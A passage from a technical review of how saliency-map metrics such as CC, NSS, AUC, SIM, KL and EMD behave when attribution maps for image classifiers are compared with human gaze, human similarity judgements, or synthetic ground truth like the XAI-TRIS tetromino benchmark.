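The method needs a density, but an attribution map's values describe a classifier's output, not the chance that someone will look at a pixel. We could convert the map as Kümmerer and colleagues converted the older gaze models, but the fitted centre bias would add information about people that the classifier never used. The result would show how well gaze can be predicted with the help of the map. That would be a reasonable test of plausibility if researchers fit the conversion on separate images and also report the score of the centre bias alone. It would be a poor test of faithfulness because the converted map is no longer the explanation.

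The method doesn't apply when researchers compare two attribution maps with each other, as in the parameter randomisation test, because there is no gaze to predict.

CC, KL and SIM compare a map with a blurred reference, so a sharp attribution map will lose points on them for its sharpness alone. Blurring the map may lower its NSS score, however. Researchers can choose a different blur for each measure, as long as they treat every explanation method the same way. Kümmerer and colleagues warn against comparing maps by eye when they were made for different measures. In their examples, the intended measure affected a map's appearance more than the choice of model did.

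### What gaze researchers report now

Recent work mostly uses the same five or six measures, including studies that compare the attention of AI models with human gaze.

| Source | CC | SIM | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC | KL | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *EgoCampus* (2025), gaze of pedestrians | yes | yes | | yes | | yes | |
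| *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Video Saliency Prediction* (2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), vision transformers | yes | yes | yes | yes | | yes | |
| *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| *TDSal* (2026), gaze during a task | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |

CC and SIM appear in every row. None of these sources lists EMD, SSIM or MI, although EMD was one of the eight measures on the older MIT benchmark.

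The video challenge ranks teams by their average rank on CC, SIM, AUC and NSS. Riche and colleagues found these four among the measures that are nearly interchangeable, so the average mostly counts the same quality four times. The ranking gives no separate credit for predicting well-calibrated probabilities.

AUC is becoming less useful for comparing the best models. On the MIT300 leaderboard, the leading model, DeepGaze MSDB, has an AUC of 0.894, and predicting each person's gaze from everyone else's gives 0.898. The same two predictions are further apart on IG, at 1.25 and 1.32 bits per fixation. *EgoCampus* also notes that AUC can saturate.

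*TDSal* illustrates why raw scores can't be compared across datasets. Its NSS of 3.46 is higher than the human limit of 3.29 on the MIT photographs, but its CC is only 0.64. We would expect this combination if people's gaze was more concentrated during the task, because concentrated gaze raises the factor $s_F/\bar F$. *TDSal* declines to compare its scores with those from free viewing.

One way to put scores on a common scale is to divide them by human agreement on the same data. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* does this for every measure, after subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from both kinds of AUC. It defines human agreement as how well the average map of half the participants predicts that of the other half. The correlation between the two halves was only 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in the other, so a model with a CC of 0.2 would reach 74% or 80% of the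 human level. These percentages are high because the participants agreed little with each other.

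## Which measures agree with people who judge the maps by eye

Another way to test a measure is to check whether its scores match people's impressions of which maps look alike. In three studies, people compared gaze predictions with a fixation map, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers displayed the maps.

### Three sets of judgements

In *A Data-Driven Metric for Comprehensive Evaluation of Saliency Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2015) used 300 photographs, with seven predictions for each. Six came from saliency models. The seventh was an average of the fixation maps in a dataset, so it was the same for every photograph from that dataset. For each question, participants saw the fixation map and two predictions in the "jet" colour scale, which runs from blue through yellow to red, and chose the prediction that looked more like the fixation map. Twenty-two people gave 50,400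 answers, eight per question. A further test on 100 photographs from another dataset brought the total to 67,200.

At least six of the eight judges chose the same map in 72% of the 6,300 main questions, compared with the 29% expected by chance. Li and colleagues tested nine measures on only the questions with this much agreement. NSS matched the judges' choices most often, at 82.7%, followed by CC and SIM. AUC came fourth at 78.0%, and shuffled AUC did poorly.

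Comparing these accuracies with a chance level of 50% makes them look more impressive than they are. Three of the models (HFT, SP and BMS) each won between 73% and 84% of their comparisons, while the other three models and the average map each won between 19% and 35%. The published win counts imply that a rule could ignore the maps, always prefer the three stronger models to the other four predictions, choose at random within each group, and still agree with people 76% of the time.

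Gide and Karam (2017), in *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric*, also used jet colours but asked for ratings. Sixteen people rated 228 maps from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) for their resemblance to the fixation map. The maps covered 12 photographs and came from 17 models, a centre blob and the fixation map itself. NSS and CC again agreed best with the ratings, and EMD agreed poorly.

EMD may have been at a disadvantage in this test. The correlation was calculated over all the photographs together, which lowers it for a measure whose typical score varies from one photograph to the next. Gide and Karam reduced this problem by dividing each score by the score of the fixation map itself, but they could not do this for EMD, whose best score is 0.

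Xia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, repeated the first study with a different display. They were concerned that distances between jet colours do not match the differences people perceive, so they showed grey maps after histogram equalisation, which spreads the values evenly from dark to light. They also added the original photograph. Sixteen people, 15 of them men, each answered all 8,400 questions, giving 134,400 answers. Each person spent at least five seconds on every question, or at least nearly 12 hours in total.

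| Measure | 2015, colour: place among nine measures | Gide and Karam, colour: rank correlation with ratings | 2018, equalised grey: accuracy on 50 held-out photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 1st | 0.76 | 57.9% |
| CC | 2nd | 0.75 | 55.9% |
| SIM | 3rd | 0.59 | 50.9% |
| AUC | 4th | 0.59 | 56.5% |
| Shuffled AUC | 5th or lower | 0.55 | 71.6% |
| KL | 5th or lower | not tested | 48.1% |
| EMD | 5th or lower | 0.45 | 47.9% |

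The 2018 accuracies cover every question, weighted by how strongly the judges agreed, so a question that split them evenly has zero weight. The test also included one easy question per photograph, a choice between the fixation map and random noise, which should have raised the scores slightly.

Even on the same 50 held-out photographs, NSS agreed with people 84.9% of the time in 2015 and 57.9% in 2018. Part of the fall is because the 2015 figure leaves out questions on which the judges disagreed. But even if NSS had done no better than chance on those questions, including them would still have put its 2015 accuracy at about 75%.

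### Why the order changed

Histogram equalisation replaces each value with roughly the share of pixels at or below it. This preserves the order of the pixel values but not the size of the gaps between them, so the maps (0,0,4,4,3,3,0,0) and (0,0,4,4,0.1,0.1,0,0) become the same picture. Their CCs with G, the reference in the eight-pixel example, are 0.73 and more than 0.99 respectively, so CC responds to a difference that the judges could not see. AUC gives both maps a perfect score.

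Equalisation should therefore favour measures that use only the order of the values. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary AUC also uses only the order, yet it did slightly worse than NSS in 2018.

The three most accurate of the ten existing measures in 2018 all correct for people's tendency to look at the centre. They were shuffled AUC, resampled AUC (67.3%) and precision (63.9%). Resampled AUC compares the places where people looked in a photograph with places they ignored there but often look at in others. Precision uses the same two sets of places and measures how much of the saliency falls where people looked. It beat ordinary AUC by seven points even though it depends on magnitudes.

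The average map probably explains part of this. It appears in 6 of the 21 pairs for each photograph, and shuffled AUC gives it a very low score. In 2015 people preferred it in 35% of its comparisons, more often than they preferred three of the real models, so its low score often didn't match their choices. In 2018 the real models usually beat it. The photograph lets judges see that a map has missed the main object, which may explain the difference.

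Opinions of at least one real model, SP, also seem to have changed. In 2015 SP won 82% of its comparisons, and NSS ranked all seven sets of predictions in the same order as people did. In 2018 NSS matched people's choices in only 46% of the comparisons that involved SP. The NSS scores for the original photographs should not have changed, so the judges must have liked SP's maps less. Equalisation makes faint background much more visible, which could have spoiled maps that looked clean in colour.

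These explanations are inferences, because Xia and colleagues changed the colours, the photograph and the judges at once. A proper test would show the same pairs to the same people in both colour schemes, with and without the photograph. Researchers could also leave the average map out of the existing answers and score the measures again. When Li and colleagues did this with the 2015 answers, the accuracy of KL and EMD each rose by about six points.

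Another easy test would be to add Spearman's rank correlation, which neither study included. Apart from ties and rounding, it equals the CC between two equalised maps, so it compares the maps as the 2018 judges saw them. If it agreed with the judges much better than CC on the original values does, equalisation would be a good explanation for much of the change.

### What people say they look at

In both studies from this group, the judges explained their choices afterwards. The most important factor was how well the brightest regions overlapped, and in 2018 they also mentioned the darkest regions. They preferred compact salient regions and a clean background, and disliked maps that marked only the borders of objects. They wanted the same number of regions as in the fixation map, with simple shapes. When neither prediction was clearly better, the 2018 judges checked the photograph to see which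 objects were highlighted in each map.

The table matches these factors with the measures, based on how each formula works.

| What people look for | Measures that respond to it | Measures that may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the brightest regions | CC, NSS, SIM | MI, which can reward a consistent mismatch |
| Compact regions | CC, NSS, EMD | AUC |
| Clean background | EMD, SSIM | AUC, and KL, which penalises zeros in the wrong place far more than haze |
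| Right number of regions | None directly, though EMD and SSIM can respond to a missing region | AUC, NSS |
| Right shape | SSIM, and the structure-measure for object masks | NSS, AUC |
| Objects in the photograph | None | All, because they compare only the maps or gaze points |

Gide and Karam show AUC's weakness by adding haze around the peaks of a fixation map. The hazy map's AUC is about as high as the original's, or higher.

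These factors can conflict. With the earlier two-target reference T = (0,4,0,0,0,0,4,0), the map H = (0,8,0,0,0,0,0,0) hits one target, while a new map, (0,0,4,0,0,4,0,0), has the right number of regions but puts each one pixel out of place. CC scores H higher, at 0.65 against −0.33, but EMD puts the new map closer to T, at a distance of 1 pixel against 2.5. The judges' explanations suggest that overlap matters most, which would favour H. However, real regions are wide enough to overlap after a small shift, and people might well prefer the new map in that case.

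The emphasis on the brightest regions also helps explain a small improvement that Gide and Karam made to NSS. They grouped nearby gaze points into clusters and weighted each point by the size of its cluster, so stray glances counted for little or nothing. This raised the rank correlation with people's ratings from 0.76 to 0.79. However, they had told the raters to consider whether the brightest areas matched and how much saliency fell where the fixation map had little, so their results partly reflect those instructions.

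Bylinskii and colleagues warn that people who compare maps by eye hardly notice small values, so KL's poor agreement with their judgments is not necessarily a fault when the maps are meant as probabilities.

### A measure trained on the judgements

Both studies from this group also trained a neural network to imitate the judges. The 2015 network takes a fixation map and two predictions, then picks the better prediction. It agreed with people 90.2% of the time on the 50 held-out photographs, about five percentage points more than NSS.

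The 2018 version gives each map its own score, so people can use it like any other measure. It consists of two identical copies of an image network. Each copy receives the fixation map and one of the two predictions, both reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, and produces a score from 0 to 1. If a share $l$ of the judges preferred the first prediction, training pushes the difference between the two scores towards

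$$r = 2l-1 .$$

For example, if 12 of the 16 judges preferred the first map, the target difference is 0.5. Other training examples set the ends of the scale, with a score of 1 for the fixation map itself and 0 for random noise.

This network reached 88.8% accuracy on the held-out photographs, 17 percentage points more than shuffled AUC. When Xia and colleagues trained it on two of the three datasets and tested it on the third, its accuracy was 85% to 86%. Unfamiliar saliency models are a harder test, because the network can't rely on recognising the style of a model that people tend to like. When one model at a time was left out of training, accuracy on comparisons with that model was 87.0% for SP, 84.4% for BMS and 78.4% for HFT. The network had therefore learned more than the style of particular models, though its advantage over shuffled AUC shrank to between 7 and 9 points for BMS and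 HFT.

It still made some odd mistakes. In another test, it scored random noise above a real model's map 5.7% of the time.

The main reason for caution is that the two networks learned from judgements that favoured different measures. The 2015 judgements agreed best with NSS and the 2018 judgements with shuffled AUC, so a network trained on one set may not predict the other well. Scores from such a network also depend on the particular display used and on a small group of judges, whose preferences are harder to inspect than a formula.

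### From gaze predictions to attribution maps

None of the three studies tested SSIM or MI, and none included attribution maps. Researchers often assume that SSIM measures how alike two attribution maps look. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), which examines how storing a model's weights at lower precision changes its explanations, describes SSIM as a measure of the "perceptual similarity" between heatmaps. *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* uses it for the same purpose. SSIM's good record on photographs does not establish that it matches human judgments of attribution maps.

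Scatterplots are perhaps a closer comparison because, like saliency maps, they have large empty areas. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) describes how Veras and Collins adapted multi-scale SSIM to predict which scatterplots people consider similar. They fitted the weights of its five scales to human judgements, then checked the result against groupings from the same study. This suggests that a version of SSIM can be useful for data displays after tuning, but is not evidence that the standard settings match human judgement.

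The display also affects how people judge attribution maps. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether GradCAM maps matched an outlined object. A third saw binary masks, a third contour lines and a third heatmaps. Each question showed the same map with nine display settings, and participants selected all the versions that captured the object well. As the overlap between map and object increased, the number of versions they selected rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. The extra detail apparently let people discount faint regions that a mask shows as fully salient.

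People also accepted maps that were too large more often than maps that were too small. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered most of the object but spilled far beyond it, and 2.4 when it stayed mostly inside the object but covered little of it. Several common measures can't reproduce this preference. Suppose one binary map covers 80% of the object but has only 20% of its own area on the object, and another covers 20% of the object with 80% of its own area on it. Both have an intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area) of 0.19 and a SIM of 0.2. In a mostly empty image, both have a CC of about 0.4. KL does separate them, because it penalizes misses heavily.

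Zhao and colleagues found that responses varied considerably even between maps with similar overlap, and concluded that automatic alignment scores are not enough. They deliberately chose ambiguous maps, so the variation would probably be smaller in an ordinary set.

Another approach infers how people compare maps from the conclusions they draw. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare an attribution map with the one they would have drawn themselves. One group of participants outlined the regions that they thought mattered for each of two possible labels. Others saw a model's attribution map and guessed which label the model had chosen. The theory assumes that the support a map gives to a label is proportional to

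$$e^{-\lambda(1-\mathrm{sim})},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the map and the average drawing for that label, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly support falls as the two become less alike. With $\lambda=5$, similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 would turn an even guess into 88% confidence in the first label.

Across 89 images, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses. Replacing cosine similarity with the sum of absolute differences made the predictions worse. This supports cosine similarity over absolute differences only indirectly, because Yang and colleagues did not ask anyone how alike two maps were. They also did not test CC, SSIM or EMD, any of which might have predicted the guesses as well or better.

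Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, came closer to asking about similarity directly. Twenty-four people rated explanations from 20 methods, and two of the six questions asked how much an explanation had changed, one after a slight alteration to the image and the other after a strong one. The rank correlation between a random participant's answer and the most common of the five answers given was 0.85 for slight alterations and 0.79 for strong ones. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the five answers include the participant's own.

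Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a network to predict the ratings, but for these two questions its rank correlation with people's answers was at most 0.22. They suggest that the questions are more subjective and that altering the images adds uncertainty. A simpler possible reason is that the network, as they describe it, receives only one explanation at a time, so it has to predict how much a map changed without having both versions as input. SSIM, CC, EMD and MI all compare two maps directly. Computing them for the saliency maps in this dataset and correlating the scores with people's answers would show how well each measure matches the amount of change people perceive, which most users of SSIM assume it captures.

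## How the measures behave when explanations are checked against gaze or known evidence

An attribution map can match people's expectations and still misrepresent the model, so researchers separate plausibility (the fit with what people find relevant) from faithfulness (the fit with what the model used). In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) tested both for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They assessed plausibility by comparing attribution maps with human gaze, and faithfulness by hiding or revealing the pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring how the model's output changed.

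Matching human gaze can conflict with being faithful to the network. In one dataset that Stefani and colleagues used, 20 people looked freely at photographs of faces and fixated mostly on the nose and the area around the eyes. The attribution maps of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classified 96% of the test faces correctly, mostly highlighted the mouth and cheeks. If the network relies on the mouth to classify expressions, a faithful map has to disagree with the gaze data.

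The same problem arises with object masks. Suppose an object covers the third and fourth pixels of the eight-pixel row, so its mask is G, but the classifier uses only the third. The faithful map is U = (0,0,8,0,0,0,0,0), which has a CC of 0.65, a SIM of 0.5 and an EMD of half a pixel against G. An explanation identical to G gets a perfect score on all three, although half its saliency is on a pixel that the classifier doesn't use.

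A score against a reference indicates faithfulness only if the reference is close to the evidence the model used. When the maps have equal totals, EMD is a metric, so if the EMD between the reference and the model's true evidence is at most 5 pixels, an explanation's EMD to the true evidence differs from its EMD to the reference by at most 5 pixels. CC gives a weaker guarantee. If the reference has a CC of 0.9 with the true evidence and the explanation has a CC of 0.9 with the reference, the CC between the explanation and the true evidence could be as low as 0.62. For a network trained on ordinary photographs, we usually don't know how close the reference is to the true evidence. Synthetic benchmarks are designed to make it close.

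### Counting shapes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues generated images of 128 × 128 pixels containing circles, squares and crosses, with at most two of each. They computed each image's label from the shapes in it. In one task the label was

$$y=0.55\,g_1+0.27\,g_2+0.18\,g_3,$$

where $g_i$ is the number of shapes of type $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then trained a network on 50,000 images to predict the label, reasoning that a network with accurate predictions must have learned the weights. The reference map uses the positions of the shapes and these weights to give every pixel its true importance.

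They tested only one explanation method, LIME, which hides parts of the image in different combinations and fits a simple model to the effects. They scored its maps with EMD and with the KL divergence from the reference to the explanation. With one method, there is no ranking of methods to compare, but the two measures disagreed about which of two datasets LIME explained better. One dataset contained mixed shapes, and the other contained only circles, in three levels of brightness. Lower scores are better on both measures. Across three labelling tasks, EMD was always lower for the mixed shapes (0.068 to 0.073) than for the circles (0.078 to 0.086), while KL was always lower for the circles (0.30 to 1.30) than for the mixed shapes (1.58 to 1.67).

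The known answer is also less certain than it seems. In the classification task, the label is 1 if $g_1-0.5\,g_2\ge 0$. With at most two shapes of each type, the label is 0 only when an image has no shapes of the first type and at least one of the second. A network can therefore get every label right by checking which types are present, without counting shapes or learning the weights. If an image has two shapes of the first type and none of the second, removing both leaves the label at 1, yet the reference marks them as the most important evidence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues noticed that LIME did worst on images where hiding every shape left the output unchanged. They attributed this to the limits of occlusion, but the formula suggests that the reference was partly responsible.

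Even in the counting tasks, a network might recognise a cross from its centre alone. Accurate predictions are good evidence that the network uses the shapes, but weaker evidence that it uses all their pixels equally.

### Thirteen methods ranked by EMD and SIM

*Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* put the same kinds of shapes on harder backgrounds: a regular pattern of lines, a single wood texture, or one of 5,640 different textures. A network trained on each dataset made nearly perfect predictions. The study compared 13 explanation methods using EMD and SIM. The table gives the average scores of six of them on the easiest and the most varied backgrounds. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output.

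| Method | Lines: EMD (lower is better) | Lines: SIM (higher is better) | Many textures: EMD | Many textures: SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| GradCAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.027 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
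| RISE | 0.913 | 0.031 | 0.302 | 0.039 |

The choice of measure changed the ranking of methods most on the lines. Guided backpropagation came first by EMD but seventh by SIM, while GradCAM came sixth by EMD and second by SIM. The rank correlation between EMD and SIM, based on the average scores of all 13 methods, was 0.69 for the lines, 0.83 for the wood and 0.85 for the many textures.

The study attributes the difference to SIM's sensitivity to small background values and says EMD ignores them. That is hard to reconcile with how EMD works, since faint saliency spread over an image has to be moved a long way. The score of 0.913 for RISE is also strange. If 1 stands for the longest distance in the image, as the group's earlier paper assumes, nearly all of RISE's saliency would have to be in one corner and nearly all the shapes in the opposite corner. The standard deviation is only 0.014, so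 this would have to happen in almost every image.

A more likely explanation is that the maps had different totals. The study's formula includes Pele and Werman's penalty for unequal totals, which could easily make up most of the score for a broad map. In that case, EMD mainly measured how much of the image each method highlighted, which favored methods with sparse maps regardless of where their saliency was.

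The SIM scores need a baseline too. If every pixel in a shape has an above-average value in the reference, a flat map has a SIM equal to the share of the image that the shapes cover. With shapes covering 3% of the image, a flat map would score 0.03, about the same as RISE.

The study concludes that methods that pass the output back through the network are more faithful than GradCAM and occlusion-based methods. Guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient took the top five places by both EMD and SIM on both kinds of natural texture, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the doubtful EMD scores. However, SmoothGrad, which also uses gradients, did poorly.

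### XAI-TRIS: pieces from Tetris on a noisy background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made the background part of the test. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain one or both of two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris. They set four classification problems:

- In the linear problem, the image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
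- The multiplicative problem uses the same positions, but the shape changes the strength of the background noise.
- In the rigid problem, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes are always present, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs.

The backgrounds are independent noise at each pixel, smoothed noise, or photographs from ImageNet. The reference is the pixels that the shapes cover. In the linear and multiplicative problems, the reference includes both positions in every image, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

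Clark and colleagues took absolute values of the attribution scores and used three measures. The first turns EMD into a score where 1 is perfect:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{EMD}}{d_{\max}},$$

where both maps have the same total and $d_{\max}$ is the longest distance between two pixels. The second, importance mass accuracy, is the share of all saliency that falls on the true pixels $F$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

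The third is precision. If the reference has $k$ pixels, precision is the share of the map's top $k$ pixels that belong to it.

The next table shows the first two for the eight-pixel row, with CC and SIM for comparison. W is the wide map (0,0,4,4,4,4,0,0), and U has all its saliency on one of G's two pixels.

| Score against G | A (near miss) | C (flat) | W (too wide) | U (half the object) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
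| EMD score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| CC | 0.33 | undefined | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| SIM | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

U gets a perfect score on mass accuracy, which does not penalize omissions. Clark and colleagues added this measure because a model may need only part of a shape, and an explanation that marks just that part should not lose points. On SIM, U scores no better than the near miss. The EMD score penalizes U only lightly, but it also penalizes the flat map only lightly.

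A high EMD score therefore doesn't always mean that a map locates the evidence well. If the only true evidence were a single point in a 64 × 64 image, a flat map would score 0.73 with the point in the centre and 0.46 with it in a corner. This dependence on position probably explains why, in the study's rigid problem, where the shape moves around, the scores of maps that make no use of the model varied much more under EMD than under mass accuracy. A flat map's mass accuracy depends only on the shape's size.

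The study tested 16 explanation methods on three kinds of classifier, each with an accuracy of about 80% or more. It also included two edge detectors, random noise and the image itself for comparison. No explanation method was best throughout. In the rigid problem with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly every explanation method by both EMD and mass accuracy. An edge detector would fail the parameter randomisation test, so a good score against a mask doesn't show that a method uses the model.

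Clark and colleagues present the scores as box plots and describe the EMD and mass-accuracy results as mostly consistent, although the best method sometimes differed between the two measures. In the linear problem with independent noise, PatternAttribution, a method designed to ignore distracting noise, was clearly the best for two of the classifiers by mass accuracy but not by EMD. Explanation methods generally scored more favourably on precision, with most of them beating the baselines in most settings.

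### Evidence that helps a model but says nothing about the label

The smoothed backgrounds contain suppressor variables, which are pixels that have no relation to the label on their own but help the model cancel noise in other pixels. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus some noise, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the same noise. The best model subtracts the second pixel from the first, so it uses both equally. XAI-TRIS counts only the first as important, so a map that marks both equally has a mass accuracy of 0.5.

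That map is faithful by the definition used here, because the model does use the second pixel. Clark and colleagues have a different goal. They argue that people often expect an explanation to show which features are related to the outcome, and that marks on a suppressor could lead a doctor to associate a disease with an irrelevant part of a scan. This concern is legitimate, but it means that an explanation method may score low on XAI-TRIS either because it misrepresented the model or because it correctly showed that the model uses the background.

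Scores generally fell when smoothed noise replaced independent noise, as we would expect from either cause. One could separate the two causes by computing a second reference from the linear classifier's weights, which are known exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) keeps the original goal and extends the test to MRI scans with artificial lesions, which have less regular shapes and more realistic surroundings than tetrominoes.

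Neither XAI-TRIS nor the shape-counting studies used structural similarity or mutual information. Baumgartner and colleagues ran a similar test with synthetic squares, which they scored with NCC, but did not compare NCC with other measures.

### Three kinds of network compared with gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which reads the image patches as a sequence. After converting each attribution map and gaze map to a distribution, they used CC and two measures based on overlap. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $R=(P+Q)/2$ is their average, the paper defines Jensen–Shannon similarity as

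$$1-\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)-\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R),$$

and chi-square similarity as

$$1-\sum_i\frac{(P_i-Q_i)^2}{P_i+Q_i}.$$

Averaging the distributions avoids the infinite values that KL divergence produces for zeros. The first score ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from −1 to 1.

On the bird photographs, the three measures largely agreed. ResNet-50 with GradCAM had a CC of 0.74 with gaze, the vision transformer 0.60 and Mamba 0.13, and the overlap measures ranked them in the same order. The measures agreed less on the chest X-rays. ScoreCAM is a method related to GradCAM that weights activation maps by their effect on the output, and "frozen" means that only the transformer's final layer and one summary token were trained.

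| Network and explanation method, X-rays | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, GradCAM | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, ScoreCAM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Vision transformer, LRP | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Frozen vision transformer, LRP | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |

The study tested six combinations of network and method on each dataset. The rank correlation between Jensen–Shannon similarity and CC, based on the study's average scores, is 0.94 for birds and 1 for faces, but −0.14 for X-rays.

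Stefani and colleagues report that freezing the transformer improved its agreement with the radiologist from 0.48 to 0.65, while its accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. By CC, however, freezing made agreement worse, so the study's apparent trade-off between accuracy and agreement with gaze exists only under the overlap measures.

The chi-square score supports the earlier suspicion that Mamba's high overlap came from comparing two broad, low-contrast maps. If two such maps are uncorrelated and each is scaled to a mean of 1, their chi-square distance is roughly the average of their variances. Mamba's distance of 0.13 therefore fits two maps whose standard deviations are about 35% of their means. For G, which highlights a quarter of its pixels, the standard deviation is 173% of the mean. Scoring a flat map against the same gaze data would show how much of the 0.82 any broad map would get.

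The Jensen–Shannon scores also don't match the paper's formula. With base-2 logarithms, as in the paper, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can be at most half the chi-square distance, so Mamba's similarity should be at least 0.94, not 0.82. The published scores fit much better if the software took the square root of the divergence and used natural logarithms, as a common Python function does by default. This would not change the ranking on a single image, but the scores would not be comparable with those from studies that follow the formula.

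CC and the two overlap measures all ignore distance, so none of them would distinguish a map that just misses the radiologist's focus from one that misses it by half the image. The paper nevertheless describes CC as the measure of spatial structure among the three.

### What conversion to a distribution removes

Stefani and colleagues set negative values to zero to convert the maps to distributions. This changed only Mamba's maps, because the other methods in the study never produce negative scores. The signed map (0,0,4,4,0,0,−40,−40) shows some evidence for the class and ten times as much against it. Setting its negative values to zero and rescaling it makes it match G perfectly on every measure.

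Gaze has no counterpart to evidence against a class, but discarding that evidence from a saliency map limits what a high score can mean. A radiologist may look at a clear patch of lung because it is evidence against pneumonia. If the network also uses the patch that way, the conversion removes it from the network's map and lowers the score. Absolute values might match gaze better, since people look at both kinds of evidence. Computing both versions would show whether Mamba's poor scores on birds and faces depend on this choice.

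### When two gaze measures contradict each other

Ayyar and colleagues compared seven explanation methods with two sets of human data. For one set, people tried to identify the architectural style in 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, which was also the network's task. The authors' own method, RFEM-Class, filters out weak attention values and accounts for the predicted class. It came first on SIM, CC, AUC and NSS.

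On 1,000 everyday scenes from SALICON, where people moved a mouse pointer to show where they were looking, the measures gave sharply different rankings. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, tied for first place on SIM at 0.716 and came second on CC at 0.673. But it came last on both AUC, at 0.494 (slightly below chance), and NSS, at −0.053.

Ayyar and colleagues suggest that AUC and NSS are lower on SALICON because its scenes contain several objects, but the blurred maps used for SIM and CC contain the same objects. NSS is a rescaled CC with the unblurred gaze points, so a CC of 0.67 with the blurred map should come with a clearly positive NSS. Blur could hide a small misalignment in a single image, but is unlikely to do so in an average over 1,000 images. A mismatch between the recorded points and the images, for example in their coordinates, seems more likely. Even the best method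 had an AUC of only 0.61, while a plain blob in the centre scored 0.78 on the photographs used by Bylinskii and colleagues. The conflict probably doesn't reflect a real difference in what the measures capture, and a similar conflict elsewhere would be a reason to check the data first.

The building photographs also allow a rough comparison of plausibility with faithfulness. Across the seven methods, CC with gaze has a rank correlation of 0.89 with performance on the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first. This is only weak evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are correlated when people and the network have the same task, because there are few methods, several of them are closely related, and the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results. AttnLRP came third on deletion but last by a wide margin on insertion, which reveals the highest-ranked pixels first.

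### Continuous and thresholded scores

Researchers who compare saliency maps with a mask often keep only the most salient pixels and treat them alike. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, examined how much this matters. They described the maps of 15 attribution methods by how scattered the saliency was and how much of it lay on the edges of the highlighted region. For the main analysis, they chose four contrasting methods: GradCAM, guided GradCAM, integrated gradients and the plain gradient.

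The four datasets contained synthetic two-dimensional shapes, synthetic three-dimensional shapes, MRI slices of brain tumours, and chest CT scans from people with and without signs of COVID-19. Each object's mask was used to make four references: the filled region, its boundary, a box around it and a small marker at its centre. The measures were intersection over union, a pointing score for whether the saliency peak is on target, the share of saliency inside the reference, and Hausdorff distance, which in its usual form is the largest gap between the two sets of pixels. Each measure had a continuous version and a thresholded version, and most thresholded versions used the top 10% of pixels. CC, SSIM, EMD and MI were not tested.

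For each explanation method, they ranked the four references by the method's score on each, then compared the continuous and thresholded rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. Tau was 0.67 for the two-dimensional shapes, meaning that five of the six pairs of references kept their order on average. For the CT scans it was −0.17, slightly worse than chance.

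Most users want to know whether the explanation methods changed rank, which these figures don't show. The published averages allow that comparison, and the table adds it for the filled-region reference.

| Dataset | Tau for references, as published | Tau for methods, filled region | Best method, continuous | Best method, thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | 0.67 | 1 | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
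| Brain MRI | 0.42 | 0.67 | Guided GradCAM | GradCAM |
| 3D shapes | 0.42 | 0.33 | Integrated gradients | GradCAM |
| Chest CT | −0.17 | 0.33 | Plain gradient | Plain gradient |

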